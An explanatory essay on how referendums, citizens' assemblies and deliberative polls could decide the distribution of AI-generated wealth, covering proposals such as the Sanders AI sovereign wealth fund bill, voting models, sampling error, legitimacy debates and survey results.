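# How publics can deliberate on distributing the gains from advanced AI

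## The gains at issue and three ways to ask the public

Public deliberation on the gains from AI means asking a population, or a sample of it, to consider who should receive the extra income and wealth that AI produces, and then to decide or to advise the people who will. The gains include the profits of AI companies, the rising value of their shares and the tax revenue from both. There are three main ways to ask the public. In a referendum, the whole electorate votes on a specific question. In a citizens' assembly, usually 40 to 200 people, chosen by lottery to match the population, hear evidence and vote on joint recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a survey, discusses balanced material and answers the survey again in private, without a joint verdict. Few public processes have dealt with AI wealth itself, so most of the evidence comes from decisions on oil and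 gas money, wealth taxes, basic income, pensions and rules for technology.

Much of the gain from AI so far is in higher share prices. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. It puts worldwide AI investment in 2026 at over $1 trillion, and reports no evidence, as of July, that AI had caused widespread disruption to the labour market. It also notes that heavy investment in a useful technology ended in a crash in the canal, railway and dot-com booms. A public that acquires a share of AI wealth would be exposed to the same risk.

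### What could be shared, and by what instruments

The most familiar instrument is a tax, which a government can put on the profits of AI companies, the capital gains of people who sell shares in them, or the total wealth of rich households. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes two versions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests funding a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, mentions wealth taxes that would pay for childcare, elder care and health care.

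A tax on AI profits may not raise enough to guarantee workers a minimum income. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which one company has a monopoly on AI and the government guarantees a minimum income to the workers whom AI can replace. The cost of the guarantee is the number of those workers multiplied by the gap between the guaranteed income and the wage they can still earn. Even a 100% profit tax can cover this cost by itself only if the monopoly's profit is at least as large. If ten million workers each fall $20,000 short, the guarantee costs $200 billion a year. If the monopoly's profit is $150 billion, the government must find the other $50 billion elsewhere, for example by taxing the wages of workers whose jobs AI makes more productive.

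Instead of taxing profits every year, a government can take shares in the companies and put them in a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. The returns can pay for public services or for a dividend, an equal cash payment to every resident. Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Alaska's fund, which the state built from oil revenue, pays a dividend, while Norway's pays for services. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that can do everything a human mind can.) They also describe universal basic capital, under which the government gives each person shares of their own to live off.

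### Current proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill would require companies to pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the US Treasury half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep all their shares, but those shares would now represent half of the company. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number.

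The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its legal home abroad while its managers stayed in the United States, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

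Congress could draw 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, for direct payments and for health care, education, housing and the environment. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund at $7 trillion and the first payment at more than $1,000 a person. That matches 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among roughly 340 million people. But the payment depends on the companies keeping their present value once a federal commission controls half the votes, and on Congress spending the whole amount on cash, which the bill does not require. The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, which fast-growing companies often don't pay, or from some other source.

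Sanders's office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if share prices fell. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a smaller fund would still mean smaller payments. The bill's own findings include the Alaska dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since. Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, argues that putting government directors with a common agenda on the boards of rival companies would lead those companies to coordinate. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate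 competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The worry about coordination has some basis in the text, which instructs all the fund's directors to advance the same goals, even against their company's financial interests. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

In a gentler version, companies would hand over shares by agreement. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest both in AI companies and in the firms that adopt AI. According to passages quoted by Futurism, policymakers and companies would work out together how to start the fund, and returns could go directly to citizens. Futurism objects that this ties people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry when tested programmes such as unemployment insurance already exist. The American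 Action Forum notes that OpenAI has reportedly considered donating shares to start the fund. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with the industry, though by July the White House had released no details.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would grow out of the country's Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million investment fund for AI start-ups. The new fund would take a share of the profit when public capital, infrastructure, data "and other scarce assets" help to create private value. His leading example is electricity. Data centres need grid connections, and companies such as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033, so a faster connection from the state is worth paying for. Sanders's bill would take half of every large AI company on the ground that the models learned from humanity's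 collective work, whereas Byrne's fund would take a share only from ventures that the state has helped. A foreign company that served British customers from data centres abroad might therefore owe little or nothing.

Byrne hopes the fund will also make workers more willing to use AI, since he expects them to be slow to adopt it if the rewards go only to investors. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026), he compared AI wealth to Britain's oil revenue, which he thinks the country wasted. The comparison matters here because oil money is the closest thing to AI wealth that publics have deliberated about.

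Economists inside the industry have compared policies more systematically. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The platform's essays do not state Google's official position. They judge each policy on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility and implementation, and durability across scenarios. A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated, multi-agent method to evaluate 24 labour, welfare and tax measures, and favours a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the state pays anyone who earns less than a threshold a fixed fraction of the shortfall. With a threshold of $30,000 and a fraction of one half, a person with no earnings receives $15,000 and a person who earns $20,000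 receives $5,000.

A public can learn from this kind of work which policies are practical, but not how much weight to give agency relative to welfare when the two conflict. A panel of citizens is at least as well placed to answer the second question as a panel of economists.

### Five questions in one

Each proposal answers several separate questions at once, and a person can agree with some of the answers and reject others.

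One question for the public is how much of the gains to take. Axios, in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that each year, every American would receive about $9. With half of the company, they would receive about $220. The harder problem is that nobody knows how large the gains will be. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analyse long-term scenarios for the US economy that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for the owners of capital, and they favour policies that work tolerably well in all of them. People could therefore choose a rule instead of an amount. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is a loose example. It gives priority to better unemployment insurance in a milder scenario, and reserves basic income,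 sovereign wealth funds and the sharing of company equity for unprecedented levels of unemployment.

One question is who the gains should come from. Sanders's bill would take shares from AI developers, chip makers, data-centre owners and robotics firms. It would not touch ordinary companies that use AI to cut their wage bills, though they may end up with much of the gain. A general tax on profits or wealth would capture more of the gain, but it would also take a good deal of money that has nothing to do with AI.

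The benefit could take the form of cash, services or ownership. The usual case for cash is that people know best what they need. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead. People may save too little of a cash payment or invest it badly. Concentrated ownership may give the owners political power that harms everyone else. And a large fund can buy assets that small savers cannot, such as stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange.

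Who should receive the money is contentious. Sanders's bill includes a finding that AI rests on the knowledge of humanity and that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go to the American people. A writer in Nairobi whose work trained the same models would get nothing. A larger dividend today would also leave a smaller fund for future generations. Neither foreign contributors nor future generations can vote in a national referendum or be chosen by a lottery of one country's present residents, but an assembly can hear witnesses on their behalf.

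Control may matter most in the long run. Under Sanders's proposal, seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. In Trammell and Ho's ranking, basic income gives citizens the least control over the capital itself, a public wealth fund gives them some through the state, and personal shareholdings give them more. Trammell and Ho describe a worry that a basic income will not last. On this argument, democracy and the welfare state developed partly because owners needed workers, and workers could strike. Once machines do the work, people living on a basic income would have no labour to withhold. They also give the counterargument that nearly every rich country already supports elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value,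 and no law of nature prevents that from continuing.

### How each mechanism runs

A referendum begins with a text, and where the law allows a citizens' initiative, campaigners write it and collect signatures to put it on the ballot. In Switzerland a committee has 18 months to gather 100,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment. Parliament then checks that the text keeps to one subject and does not breach the mandatory rules of international law. It recommends that voters accept or reject the text and may place a counter-proposal on the same ballot. The government sends every voter a booklet that includes the committee's arguments, and the two sides campaign. The amendment passes if it wins both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

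In many other countries the government or parliament chooses the question. Britain's Parliament passes a separate act for each national referendum and decides in that act whether the result will have legal force. An independent Electoral Commission advises it on whether voters will understand the wording. The United States holds no national referendums, but about half of its states allow citizens' initiatives, which American voters could use to create a state AI fund but not a federal one.

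In a referendum, people vote yes or no on a fixed text. If the text were Sanders's bill, a voter who wanted the $1,000 but disliked having government directors on company boards would have to accept or reject both, and the vote total would not show which part had won the votes. A ballot can split a package into several questions, but then voters may approve the payment and reject the tax that pays for it.

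A citizens' assembly starts with a remit, the question its members must answer. The commissioning body, usually a government or parliament and sometimes a charity or university, writes the remit. Organisers send invitations at random, then draw members by lottery from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The members meet over several weekends and are often paid for their time.

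Assembly members first hear evidence from experts, interest groups and people with direct experience, and question them. In principle, a member could ask the chief executive of an AI company and a trade unionist the same question. A secretariat, often with an advisory group, picks most of these witnesses. The members then talk in small groups, each with a facilitator whose job is to keep the discussion on the subject and let quieter people speak. The groups draft proposals, the whole assembly amends them, and a final vote decides which become recommendations. The assembly's report usually gives the vote for each one. The commissioning body then responds to the recommendations and can usually reject them. Unlike a referendum, an assembly can add an option that nobody offered at the start, such as a fund with directors chosen by lottery, if its remit allows.

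The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, then invite its members to a meeting, typically over a weekend or online. Everyone first receives a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee that includes people from rival camps checks for balance. At the meeting, participants discuss the proposals in small groups with facilitators and agree on questions to put to panels of competing experts. At the end, each person privately fills in the same questionnaire again. The group does not vote or draft anything. The organisers and their sponsor write the survey questions, so they decide which issues participants can give opinions on.

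The result is a measured change of opinion. Organisers can separate the effect of deliberation from that of the week's news by surveying a control group that does not deliberate at the same two times. The effect is the participants' change minus the control group's change. If average support for an AI dividend on a ten-point scale rises from 5.0 to 6.2 among participants and from 5.0 to 5.3 in the control group, the effect is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9 points. Researchers often express the effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, to compare questions that use different scales. If the SD of the answers is 3 points, an effect of 0.9 points is 0.3 SD.

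Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics, small groups that organisers choose by lottery to deliberate for a larger public. Members of an assembly agree on a text and put their names to it, whereas in a deliberative poll a researcher computes an average of participants' answers. This difference is easy to overlook in the news because journalists tend to write that "citizens backed" something in either case.

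### How to compare them

Five tests make it possible to compare the mechanisms, whatever the subject.

Researchers can check whether participants are informed by asking factual questions before and after deliberation, for example how much a 2% stake would pay per person. This is harder for AI wealth than for most subjects because experts disagree on the size and timing of the gains. A well-informed participant may still not know whether the fund will be worth $7 trillion or a tenth of that, so it may be more useful to check whether people understand what the choice depends on.

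The people who take part may not represent the public. A referendum is open to the whole electorate, but those who vote may differ from those who don't. A mini-public can match the census on age and education and still attract people who are unusually interested in politics or unusually trusting of government. When the question is about money, the first characteristics to check are income and wealth.

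Campaigns can steer the result by spending money, facilitators by nudging the discussion, and organisers by choosing friendly experts. Agenda control, the power over which options people consider and in what order, works earlier and is harder to see. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that covered 79 policy ideas for AI and the economy. No ballot paper or weekend meeting can adequately cover 79 options, so somebody has to shorten the list, and the companies that stand to lose half their shares have strong reasons to want to influence which options remain.

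Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or follow the news, as distinct from what they think of it. Someone may favour an AI dividend but never vote on that basis. When an issue has low salience, a government can easily ignore a verdict on it. In a country of sixty million, nearly everyone will be unaware of an assembly of a hundred people unless journalists or politicians take it up.

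Some referendums change the law by themselves, but most mini-publics only advise, so their effect depends on uptake, meaning what governments do with their recommendations. Uptake is easy to exaggerate, because a government can adopt the recommendations it already liked and call the mini-public a success.

All five tests bear on legitimacy, which has two senses. In the normative sense, a decision is legitimate if it deserves acceptance, which is a matter for argument about fairness and reasons. In the perceived sense, it is legitimate if people do accept it, which researchers can find out by asking them, including those who lost. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. A well-informed and fair assembly could recommend a fund that the public rejects because it has never heard of the assembly, and a misleading campaign could win a referendum whose result everybody accepts.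 Perceived legitimacy matters in its own right for a fund that must keep paying out for decades, through changes of government and falls in the stock market, because any later majority can wind the fund up.

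## What theory predicts when a public divides money

Economists have modeled how a population votes on dividing money, and political theorists have argued about whether people should accept the result. The economic models usually assume that people vote for whatever leaves them with more money. Few economists think voters care only about money, but the assumption yields exact predictions, which make it easier to see where real voters behave differently.

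### The voter in the middle

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, built the standard model. In it, a government taxes all income at a single rate, t, and pays out the revenue in equal amounts. A voter with income y pays ty and receives tȳ, where ȳ is the mean income, so the voter gains t(ȳ − y). If the mean income is $80,000 and the tax rate is 5%, a voter who earns $60,000 pays $3,000, receives $4,000 and gains $1,000, while a voter who earns $100,000 loses $1,000.

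A few very high incomes pull the mean income above the median, which is the income of the person in the middle. More than half of voters would therefore gain from a flat tax whose revenue is shared equally, and if the tax had no side effects, they would vote for a rate of 100%. *The Political Economy of Redistribution Policy* (Bellani and Ursprung, 2016), a review of the research, uses this prediction as its benchmark because it is so plainly false, then examines what keeps voters from choosing that rate.

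Meltzer and Richard answer that taxes make people work less, which shrinks the pool. If each percentage point of tax makes everyone earn half a percent less than they would untaxed, a 40% rate lowers mean income from $80,000 to $64,000 and the $60,000 voter's income to $48,000. One more point of tax would cost this voter $480. It would add $640 to the equal payment if everyone went on working as before. But mean income would drop by another $400, which at a 40% rate loses $160 of revenue per person, so the payment would rise by only $480. Since the cost and the gain are equal, the voter prefers to keep the rate at 40%.

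If this voter has the median income, 40% wins. Poorer people want at least that much, so together with the median voter they can defeat any lower rate. Richer people can defeat any higher rate in the same way. Meltzer and Richard conclude that almost everyone except the median voter would have preferred some other rate, so an overwhelming majority can complain about a tax that no rival proposal could beat.

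### If AI widens the gap

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why AI may widen the gap between mean and median income. People differ only moderately in how much they can earn by working, because everyone has one brain, but they can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The paper cites US Gini coefficients (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. As machines take over more tasks, more of the national income goes to the owners of capital.

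Meltzer and Richard's model predicts that voters would respond by voting for higher taxes. If mean income rises to $100,000 while the median voter's stays at $60,000, a 5% tax brings that voter a net $2,000 instead of $1,000. If taxes reduce work effort as much as before, the voter's preferred rate rises from 40% to 57%.

The model needs changes before it fits AI wealth, though. It contains no capital, so a tax can discourage only work. A tax on AI profits would instead discourage investment or drive it abroad. A one-time levy on existing shares, like the one in Sanders's bill, would discourage nothing if it was unexpected and everyone believed the government would never repeat it. But a selfish median voter who owned no shares would then want to take all of them, and investors who understood this would not believe a promise never to repeat the levy.

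If foreigners own the AI companies, the profits do not raise residents' mean income, and a tax on residents cannot capture them. Growiec and colleagues remark that inequality within such a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to AI systems acting on their own behalf. In most countries, the median voter may therefore have much less to divide than in the United States.

Voters may also be able to decide how much automation to allow. *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models an election in which parties promise limits on automation and a share of the proceeds. When automation is very productive, the winning party allows all of it and shares out the whole surplus, and most workers gain. When the surplus is small, the winning party limits automation enough to protect skilled workers, including the median worker, and gives nothing to the less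 skilled workers whose jobs remain exposed. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli), the median voter allows less automation than the market would produce whenever wealth is more concentrated than earnings. This kind of voting protects people below the median only when their interests coincide with the median voter's.

All these models treat the vote as final. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model what the owners of capital would do if they could refuse to share. Workers may revolt, and a state that represents the owners can prevent this by redistributing or by repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while redistribution costs more as automation advances because the owners must make up for a growing gap. Suppose repression costs 10% of output, and the payments needed to keep the peace cost 4% today and 12% in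 twenty years. The owners would share today and repress later. In an extension that starts from a democracy, the owners eventually back a coup.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners care only about money, and it fails if repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. The historical evidence Acemoglu and colleagues cite is also mixed. Mexico repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while the United States found new ways to compensate coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943. Still, the model gives a reason to settle the division early, when sharing costs owners little.

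### Why electorates depart from the model

Inequality has risen sharply in some countries, so researchers can check whether voters reacted. In the United States, the average income of the top tenth is now about thirty times that of the second-poorest tenth, three times the ratio of the early 1980s. Yet according to *Demand for Redistribution in the Age of Inequality*, American support for redistribution has hardly moved since the 1970s and British support has fallen. The gap in attitudes between rich and poor Americans has narrowed. Germany, where support rose along with inequality, is one of the few cases that fit the model. Government policy fits it a little better than public opinion does. Bellani and Ursprung report that countries with more unequal incomes before tax redistribute more, but that the middle class, which decides policy in the model, often gets little of it.

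Many people are mistaken about how unequal their country is. *What do people value in equality?*, a review by Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), finds that telling them the facts changes their beliefs but has little effect on their demand for redistribution. The evidence is mixed for another old idea, that poor people vote against taxes because they expect to be rich one day.

Ideas of fairness explain more. Grimalda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans moved money between a real entrepreneur who earned more than $100,000 and a real person who earned less than $10,000. The number of patents the entrepreneur's firm held and the number of people it employed made almost no difference. How hard the poor person worked mattered more, and rich and poor participants alike allocated less to people who worked less than six hours a day. The same review reports that 38.7% of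 respondents want to equalise opportunities, 35.2% want no redistribution and 25.6% want to equalise outcomes.

These findings have mixed implications for AI wealth. In the experiment, inventing something valuable did not protect the entrepreneur's money, so AI founders can't count on public gratitude to protect theirs. But a public that judges people by their effort might be stingy towards those who have stopped working, unless it accepts that AI took their jobs. An assembly could hear directly from these people, while a model that includes only incomes can't account for what they would say.

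Self-interest can also work against redistribution. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that Western European workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI support redistribution less, apparently because they expect AI to raise their pay. If it does not, their views could change quickly.

Other explanations are political. Bellani and Ursprung use a series of models to show that rich people can buy off the middle class with public services that benefit it more than the poor. Parties in an ordinary election also bundle taxation with religion, immigration and other issues, so a voter who likes a party's tax plan may still vote against the party. A referendum on an AI dividend would separate the dividend from those issues, so it might come closer to the model than an election does.

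### Voting in circles

In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters choose only a tax rate. If they can choose any division, majority rule may never settle on one. Take $100 and three groups of equal size, A, B and C, and write (60, 40, 0) for the division that gives $60 to A, $40 to B and nothing to C. If somebody proposes (0, 60, 40) instead, B and C both gain, so it wins by two to one. Then (40, 0, 60) defeats (0, 60, 40) with the votes of A and C. But (60, 40, 0) defeats (40, 0, 60) with the votes of A and B, which returns the public to the first division. No compromise ends this cycle, because two of the groups can always gain by taking from the third. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0).

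When majority preferences form a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. A chair who wants (60, 40, 0) first puts the other two divisions against each other. The winner, (40, 0, 60), then loses to (60, 40, 0). A chair who wanted either of the other divisions could get it the same way, since whichever division enters last wins.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options differ in several respects, a chair can usually find a series of majority votes that leads from almost any option to almost any other, including one that leaves everybody worse off. For example, suppose groups A, B and C start with a $100 split of (40, 30, 30). A and B prefer (50, 40, 0), B and C prefer (0, 50, 10) to that split, and A and C prefer (10, 0, 20) to the one after. Each majority voted for its own gain, but every group ends up with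 less than it had at the start, and $70 has disappeared.

The chair in this example needs voters who consider only the two options in front of them. People who saw where the votes were heading would reject the first step, and members of an assembly who talk for several weekends are more likely to see this than voters in a series of separate referendums. Chairs also find it much harder to pull a majority away from the centre when most opinions lie near a middle position, but a plain division of money has no such position.

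In practice, rules stop majorities from endlessly replacing one division of the money with another, which shifts power to whoever writes the rules. A flat tax with an equal payment is one such rule, as Bellani and Ursprung explain, because it leaves a single number to vote on and the median voter's choice wins. An assembly asked only how large an equal dividend should be will therefore probably reach a stable answer. But it could not give more to people who have lost their jobs to AI, which may be what some members care about most.

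A broad remit creates a different problem if the assembly votes on each recommendation separately. If three equal groups are to share the money, the splits (60, 40, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60) would each win two thirds of the votes against paying out nothing. The assembly's report would then contain three popular recommendations that no government could carry out together, and the government would choose the one it preferred. Asking members to rank the options would at least reveal the conflict.

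Whoever drafts a referendum proposal can move the result away from what the median voter wants. Suppose that voter wants the state to own 10% of the AI companies, and dislikes a stake that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. If the proposal fails, the state gets nothing. The voter prefers 19% to nothing, so a committee that wants a big fund can propose 19% and win. If the companies draft the text, they can propose 1% and also win. The Swiss system allows a counter-proposal on the same ballot, which limits this power because a drafter who strays too far from 10% may lose to a rival who stays closer.

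### Why learning rarely pays

The models so far assume that voters know what the proposals would do. Finding out takes time, and a single vote almost never decides the result. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on a $1,000 dividend, and the yes share could be anywhere between 45% and 55%. That range covers a million possible totals, so the chance that one vote breaks a tie is about one in a million. A selfish voter's expected gain from voting the right way is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify spending five minutes on the official booklet. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. Meltzer and Richard accept that it can be "rational to avoid learning details", but think that voters still notice the general level of taxes. For an AI fund the details matter a lot, such as whether the fund may sell its shares to pay the dividend.

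Voters who care about other people have more reason to learn about the choice. If the better option is worth $100 to each of 15 million people, it is worth $1.5 billion in total, and a vote with a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth $1,500 to the country. Someone who puts even a small weight on strangers might therefore read the booklet.

Some people vote to express who they are. Bellani and Ursprung point out that when a single vote has almost no effect on the outcome, self-interest has less influence on how people vote, and they can back a proposal because it feels generous or because their friends back it. A majority might then adopt a policy that hardly anybody would choose if the decision were theirs alone. This could raise or lower support for an AI dividend, depending on whether sharing the wealth or standing up to the government feels more respectable at the time.

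One vote is far more likely to decide the outcome in a small group. In an assembly of 101 people, with opinion as uncertain as in the referendum above, one member has about a 7% chance of breaking a tie. If the government follows one recommendation in five, the chance of deciding policy falls to about 1.4%, still some 14,000 times higher than in the referendum. On a $1,000 dividend, that chance is worth $14 to a selfish member. This is too little to make up for a lost weekend, so organisers also pay members, bring experts to them and put them in a room where others will ask for their reasons. In a deliberative poll nobody casts a deciding vote, so these arrangements provide nearly all of the incentive.

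The same calculation applies to lobbying. An AI company gains almost nothing by changing one voter's mind in a referendum but may gain a great deal by persuading one member of an assembly of 101.

### What a sample can tell

A small group chosen by lottery will differ from the population by chance. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people in the group. That gives ±14 percentage points for 50 people, ±10 for 100 and ±5 for 370. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is about the same for 370 people in the United States as for 370 in Ireland, because it hardly depends on the size of the population.

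Suppose 55% of a population would favour an AI fund if everybody deliberated. A random assembly of 50 would still produce a majority against it about one time in five, and an assembly of 370 about one time in forty. A 28 to 22 vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the public would conclude, but a 40 to 10 vote is strong evidence that most people would agree.

The formula assumes a purely random sample whose members answer independently, and real mini-publics meet neither condition. Many people decline the invitation, and if those who accept think differently about money, a larger sample won't correct the result. People in the same small group also influence one another, and their facilitator influences them too. Researchers have measured the facilitator's effect in experiments on oil and gas money. If members of groups of ten become slightly more alike than strangers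 (a correlation of 0.05 between their answers), 370 people provide about as much information as 255 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±5 to ±6 percentage points.

Small minorities may be missing from an assembly. One with 100 members has a 37% chance of including nobody from the richest 1%, who would pay much of any tax on AI wealth. The same is true of an occupation that makes up 1% of the population, such as one that AI has just made redundant. Organisers can invite such people as witnesses, but without a vote.

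### Who may decide for everyone else

Even a perfect sample leaves open why the rest of the population should accept its conclusions. James Fishkin, the inventor of the deliberative poll, argued in *When the People Speak* (2009) that democracy should give everyone's views equal weight, involve most of the people and let them think the matter through, but that trying to achieve any two of these tends to undermine the third. He called this a trilemma. A referendum offers equality and participation, but voters have little reason to deliberate. A mini-public offers deliberation, and equality because everyone has the same chance of an invitation, but it leaves nearly everyone out. A public consultation open to all can combine participation with discussion, but those who turn up will be the people with the most time and the most at stake. In a consultation on AI wealth, they might be company staff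 and committed activists.

The trilemma is a claim about practical limits, and money can ease them. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which voters would meet to discuss an election and be paid $150 each. Paying 100 million people would cost $15 billion, which is a lot for one vote but little compared with the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects the AI fund to hold.

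The political scientist Hélène Landemore would go further than Fishkin and let people chosen by lottery make laws. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance to govern. A varied group of ordinary people may also solve problems better than a uniform group of clever ones. Her assemblies would stay open to outside proposals, and a majority of the population would have to authorise the system as a whole. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance, independent of AI companies and national governments. They think that rival companies and countries would all prefer a shared slowdown if each could trust the others, so a witness that everyone believes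 could make one possible. Dividing money is harder in this respect, because the parties want different things even when they trust each other completely.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects the idea that selection by lottery can give an assembly authority. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) starts from the ideal that people who must obey laws should be able to see themselves as their authors. Assembly members hear evidence that others don't, and the more this changes their minds, the less they resemble the public they represent. If the assembly then settles on a 5% stake in AI companies, everyone else has to accept a conclusion they may not share, from people they did not choose and cannot remove, which Lafont calls blind deference. Matching the assembly to the census doesn't solve this problem, because a truck driver in the assembly may disagree with one outside it.

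One reply to Lafont is that people often defer to juries, central banks and politicians without following their reasons. Lafont can answer that voters can remove politicians, who can change the laws governing juries and central banks, whereas an assembly disbands after its last meeting. Landemore's provisions for outside proposals and majority approval partly meet this objection by making the assembly accountable as an institution, though its individual members remain unaccountable.

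Another reply is that mini-publics can advise the public without claiming authority over it. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that citizens can treat a mini-public as a trusted adviser, like a well-informed friend, and remain free to ignore it. Fishkin similarly defends the deliberative poll as evidence of what the public would think under good conditions. Lafont herself sees a use for mini-publics that challenge the majority or draw attention to a neglected issue, so long as the public then debates the question itself.

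Her objection is therefore strongest against assemblies that make binding decisions, and on AI wealth it applies especially to disagreements about values. Non-members could sensibly rely on an assembly's finding that a 2% stake would pay each person only a few dollars a year, and they could check it. They have much less reason to accept its view that a pensioner should receive as much as a driver who lost their job to AI, because members have no special knowledge of what is fair. A referendum after the assembly would give everyone a say on that, but voters would again have little reason to study the text. They could now take the assembly's advice if they trusted it, and researchers have tried to measure that trust by surveying people who did not take part.

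## What surveys find when people have not deliberated

Pollsters have asked thousands of people how they would share AI wealth, without first briefing them or giving them time to discuss it. The answers show public opinion before any assembly or campaign begins, and they depend heavily on which options the question offers and whether it includes a cost.

### Half of every AI company

The most widely reported figure, that nearly seven in ten Americans want AI companies to hand half of their shares to the public, comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Verasight, a polling firm that screens its panel for automated respondents, questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders introduced his bill. Respondents read that a senator's bill would require AI companies to place 50% of their stock in "a fund owned by the American public", and then chose to support or oppose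 it. Of those questioned, 69% supported the bill, 21% strongly and 48% "somewhat".

A random half of the sample saw that version. The other half saw the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% of them supported the proposal. That is five points lower, or about 0.1 SD, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size between two groups of roughly 850 people. The gap was larger among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of them supported the transfer when the senator was unnamed and 48% when the question named Sanders, so roughly one Republican in nine was apparently judging the senator rather than the proposal.

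The question about a compulsory transfer of shares gave respondents no way to say they didn't know, although other questions in the same survey did. When Verasight asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% were not sure. When it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. The share transfer is no easier to judge, so many of the people who "somewhat" supported it probably had no settled opinion.

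The question also left out what the transfer would cost and who would pay. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds more than $40,000 of technology companies with large AI businesses. If those businesses account for half of the companies' value, the transfer would take about $10,000 from this person, and a $1,000 annual dividend would take ten years to make up the loss. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of surveys by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that advises Democrats, 38% of Americans reported having a retirement or investment account.

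The respondents did not read about the $1,000 payment either, so the question left out the best argument for the bill and one of the best against it. News coverage can hide these omissions. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, describes the payment and the fund's bipartisan commission alongside the 69% figure, so a reader could easily assume that the public had approved both. "Owned by the American public" also sounds friendlier than "managed by seven commissioners whom the president appoints", though both are accurate.

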